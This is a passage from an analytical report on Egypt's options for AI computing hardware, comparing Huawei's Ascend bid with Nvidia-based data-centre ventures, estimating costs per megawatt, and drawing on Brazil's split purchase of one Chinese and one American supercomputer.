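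Experience in the Gulf suggests that Washington cares more about which company receives the chips than about whether Huawei works elsewhere in the country. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department still authorised Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and gave G42 the same allowance (Soliman, 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*).

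Especially sensitive technology can be an exception. In 2021 the Emirates suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighters, partly because Washington was worried about Huawei equipment in the country's mobile networks. American officials might have similar worries about Egypt if its armed forces used Huawei's machines alongside American weapons.

### Africa Data Centres Egypt

Less than a week after Xi left Cairo, Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies and Elsewedy Electric agreed to set up Africa Data Centres Egypt. Vodafone would bring business customers, Cassava would contribute its experience of running African data centres, and Elsewedy, an Egyptian engineering group, would handle the power supply and construction. The state has an indirect interest through Telecom Egypt, which owns about 45% of Vodafone Egypt.

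The first phase would supply 20 MW within three years and attract about $200 million of foreign investment. The partners hope eventually to reach 200 MW and $1 billion. Many headlines give only the larger figures, including Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt launches $1bn data centre project, first sovereign AI facility*. An AFP report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan also puts the billion dollars in its headline but explains the smaller first phase in the text. W.Media's *Egyptian data center venture targets US$ 1 billion investment* (2026) reports that the minister "anticipates" the investment, which is a weaker claim than saying the money is in place.

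On the same day, Vodafone Business and Cassava signed what Tanner calls a "separate but related" agreement to create an "AI factory", a centre for training and running AI models, within the larger project. Elsewedy is not a party to that agreement. The main venture would provide the buildings and power, while the AI factory would rent out computing on Nvidia chips. The rest of the 200 MW could go to ordinary servers or to customers with their own machines.

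Cassava Technologies' *Launch of Egypt’s First National AI Factory Through Vodafone Business Partnership* gives no chip count, power capacity or separate budget for the AI factory. The company says the project is part of Vodafone Egypt's plan to invest more than 20 billion pounds, roughly $400 million, in the current financial year, but that sum covers the operator's whole business. Tech Africa's *Egypt’s first AI data centre targets 20 MW and $1bn* noted that the partners had also not named a site or an opening date.

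Government bodies are among the intended customers, so a ministry could rent Nvidia chips through Vodafone even if the government bought Ascend chips in its own tender. This would be the easiest way for the state to use both, since Vodafone's and Cassava's engineers would run the Nvidia machines. It would suit an AI tutor for schools better than a system that handles police records, because the companies' administrators might be able to see the data.

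### Whether the investment includes the chips

The first phase would cost $10 million per megawatt, and the full project $5 million per megawatt. The Emirati company Khazna planned a 25 MW data centre in Cairo for $250 million, according to CairoScene's *UAE-Based Khazna Will Establish $250 Million Data Centre in Egypt*. That is also $10 million per megawatt, so the first phase's budget looks about right for a building with its power and cooling equipment.

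Filling the building with AI chips would cost much more. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports that 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, would fill a data centre of about 100 MW, which is 350 chips per megawatt. If all the power went to eight-chip B300 servers drawing 14 kilowatts each, each megawatt would support about 570 chips. The table uses both densities and a price of $570,000 to $680,000 per server.

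| | First phase | Full project |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 20 MW | 200 MW |
| Announced investment | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Investment per megawatt | $10 million | $5 million |
| Building at Khazna's cost per megawatt | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Nvidia servers to fill it | $0.5–1 billion | $5–10 billion |

The announced sums therefore cannot include enough chips to fill the data centre. At Khazna's cost, the building would use all of the first $200 million. If it cost half as much, the remaining $100 million would buy about 1,200 to 1,400 B300s in complete servers. Cassava, its lenders or its customers would have to pay for most of the computing power separately.

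The $1 billion looks low even without chips. The last 180 MW would cost $4.4 million per megawatt, less than half the rate for the first 20 MW. Later phases can share roads, offices and a grid connection, but those savings probably don't explain the whole difference. The partners may be leaving out equipment that customers would install, or the figure may be a rough target. Either way, the average of $5 million per megawatt is an optimistic basis for estimating the cost of other Egyptian data centres.

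The first phase could still match the 8-bit speed of the whole Ascend order in Huawei's bid with 448 B300s, which would draw 0.8 MW, or 4% of its 20 MW. If the owners filled all 20 MW at the lower density, they would have 7,000 B300s and about 16 times that speed. This is only a calculation for now, because nobody has announced a chip purchase for the site.

### Other projects with American links

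Senior staff from the telecommunications regulator, the state's IT industry agency and Telecom Egypt attended Hendy's meeting with Heka Data and its American partners on 3 September, according to Telecompaper. Their presence suggests that the government took the proposal seriously. The participants discussed how an AI hub could use Egypt's submarine cables and fibre network.

*Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 24 September that the ministry was also preparing a memorandum with Nvidia on AI, computing and digital skills. The ministry had signed its memorandum with the Chinese planning agency three weeks earlier. If the Nvidia memorandum is like most such documents, it will set out areas for cooperation and leave any purchase of chips to a later contract.

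Another project emerged in November. The American technology company Aedan Looking Glass and the Saudi-backed developer Magnom Properties plan to spend $750 million on an AI data centre in the New Administrative Capital, according to XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (2026). At $10 million per megawatt, that would pay for a 75 MW building without any chips. If the budget also had to cover enough B300 servers to fill the building, it would pay for only about 13 to 21 MW.

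| Project | Parties | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Africa Data Centres Egypt | Vodafone Business, Cassava, Elsewedy | Agreement signed, terms not public |
| AI factory | Vodafone Business, Cassava | Agreement signed, terms not public |
| Heka Data hub | Heka Data, American developers | Exploratory talks |
| Memorandum on AI and computing | Communications ministry, Nvidia | In preparation in September |
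| New Administrative Capital data centre | Aedan Looking Glass, Magnom | Partnership announced |

Only the first two are known to have signed agreements, and even those may let a partner withdraw under certain conditions. No American chip licence for any of the five had become public by early December.

The Commerce Department announced its Gulf approvals six months after Trump's visit in May 2025, naming the buyers, the type of chip and the maximum number. Just Security describes licensing during those months as slow. The department might not announce a much smaller Egyptian licence, since it normally keeps individual applications confidential. The Egyptian projects may also not have applied yet, because a company has little reason to order chips years before it has a building for them.

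### The claim that the deal went to Washington

Lee's headline, "Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington", suggests that the United States won a contest with China. Lee describes, in order, Huawei's bid, an American response, Xi's visit, Hendy's meeting with the American developers, and the Nvidia-based data centre. That order makes the data centre look like the result of American diplomacy.

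There is little evidence for this. None of the venture's three founding companies is American, and the State Department is not known to have helped arrange it. In 2025, well before Bloomberg reported Huawei's bid, Cassava named Egypt as one of five African countries where it planned AI factories with Nvidia chips. Nvidia would gain a customer, but the number of chips is unknown. Lee cites the final target of $1 billion and 200 MW but leaves out the much smaller first phase.

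Lee is more convincing about the wider region. At $71,000 to $85,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, 35,000 Blackwell chips would cost about $2.5 billion to $3 billion. Either Gulf authorisation could therefore be worth more than ten times the largest Chinese technology deal with a published value that Lee found in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. American companies have a large lead in Gulf AI data centres, but this does not show which supplier the Egyptian government will choose.

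The private projects could still affect the tender. If ministries could rent enough Nvidia computing from Vodafone, the government might order fewer Ascend chips or cancel the purchase. Or it might want the Huawei machines more, to avoid depending entirely on private companies using American technology. There is no evidence yet that the government has treated any private project as a replacement for the Ascend purchase.

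### Brazil's two supercomputers

Brazil is the clearest example of a government trying to divide its purchases. Its original AI plan called for one very powerful supercomputer. The science minister, Luciana Santos, said the government had rewritten the plan to buy two, one American and one Chinese, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil to order two supercomputers, one from each superpower*. On 20 August 2026, six days before news of the Egyptian bid, the government announced investments of 2.3 billion reais (about $444 million).

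The larger share, 1.3 billion reais ($251 million), is for a system in the state of Rio de Janeiro. Brazil's national education and research network will build it with Huawei and iFlytek, the companies that made the offer to Egypt. Ayres reported for Reuters that they will use it mainly to develop large language models. Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that these include models in Portuguese. Egypt could likewise work with the two companies on Arabic models without buying their surveillance software.

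Brazil plans to spend the other 1 billion reais ($193 million) on a machine in the north-eastern state of Rio Grande do Norte, which it will buy through a public tender. The machine is meant to reach 7,200 PFLOPS and start operating in late 2027, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2026). If the PFLOPS figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, the machine would be about 3.6 times as fast as Huawei's whole Egyptian order.

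The Next Web's *Brazil is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American* (2026) describes the second machine as "expected to go to Nvidia", which is more cautious than its headline. Unnamed officials told reporters that they expected Nvidia to win, as CDO Magazine also reported. LatinNews describes Nvidia as one of the favourites in a tender that Brazil had still to hold, so in August the American purchase was likely but not yet signed.

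The Brazilian government said its strategy was "not to depend on a single company, technology or country". The Next Web judges that the split is somewhat less efficient but offers Brazil protection. If the United States restricted support for one machine, researchers could move their most important work to the other. They would have to adapt their software first, and the remaining machine might not have enough capacity for everyone.

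Brazil's plan also met a new obstacle within three months, when the November rule added Brazil to the countries that need a licence for advanced AI chips. There is no evidence that the Huawei project was the reason, but the American half of the plan may now depend on a licence that Brazil did not need when it announced the two machines. Brazil has shown that a government can plan and fund a divided purchase, but it will not be clear that both suppliers' governments will allow one until the two machines are running.

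### How Egypt could divide its tender

If Egypt followed Brazil's example, it would make the most sense to use Nvidia chips for training and Ascend chips for inference, where Huawei's slower arithmetic matters less. Egypt could replace the proposed training cloud with 40 Nvidia servers and still buy the 600 inference chips from Huawei.

| Arrangement | Estimated cost of servers, including chips, at 2026 prices |
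|---|---|
| 2,008 Ascend 950DTs | $40–112 million |
| 320 B300s for training and 600 Ascend 950DTs for inference | $35–61 million |
| 448 B300s | $32–38 million |

Using both kinds of chip would probably cost somewhat more than an all-Nvidia system with the same arithmetic speed, though it would provide more memory for inference. Huawei might charge more per chip for a smaller order, or lose interest if it did not get the training cloud. Running two systems would also cost more than running one.

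If Egypt divided the order, it would still face the legal risks of both suppliers. A company that ran both halves could lose access to Nvidia's support and equipment because of a dispute over the Huawei chips. Brazil plans to put its machines in different states. Egypt could use two sites in or near Cairo, but it should also give them separate operators and networks, so that the US government can check who uses the American chips without inspecting the Chinese ones.

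Washington might still make a ban on Huawei's AI chips a condition of any government purchase. Egypt can find out before it commits by asking Huawei and the American companies to price training and inference separately, and asking the Commerce Department whether it would license the Nvidia chips in a system split between Nvidia and Huawei.
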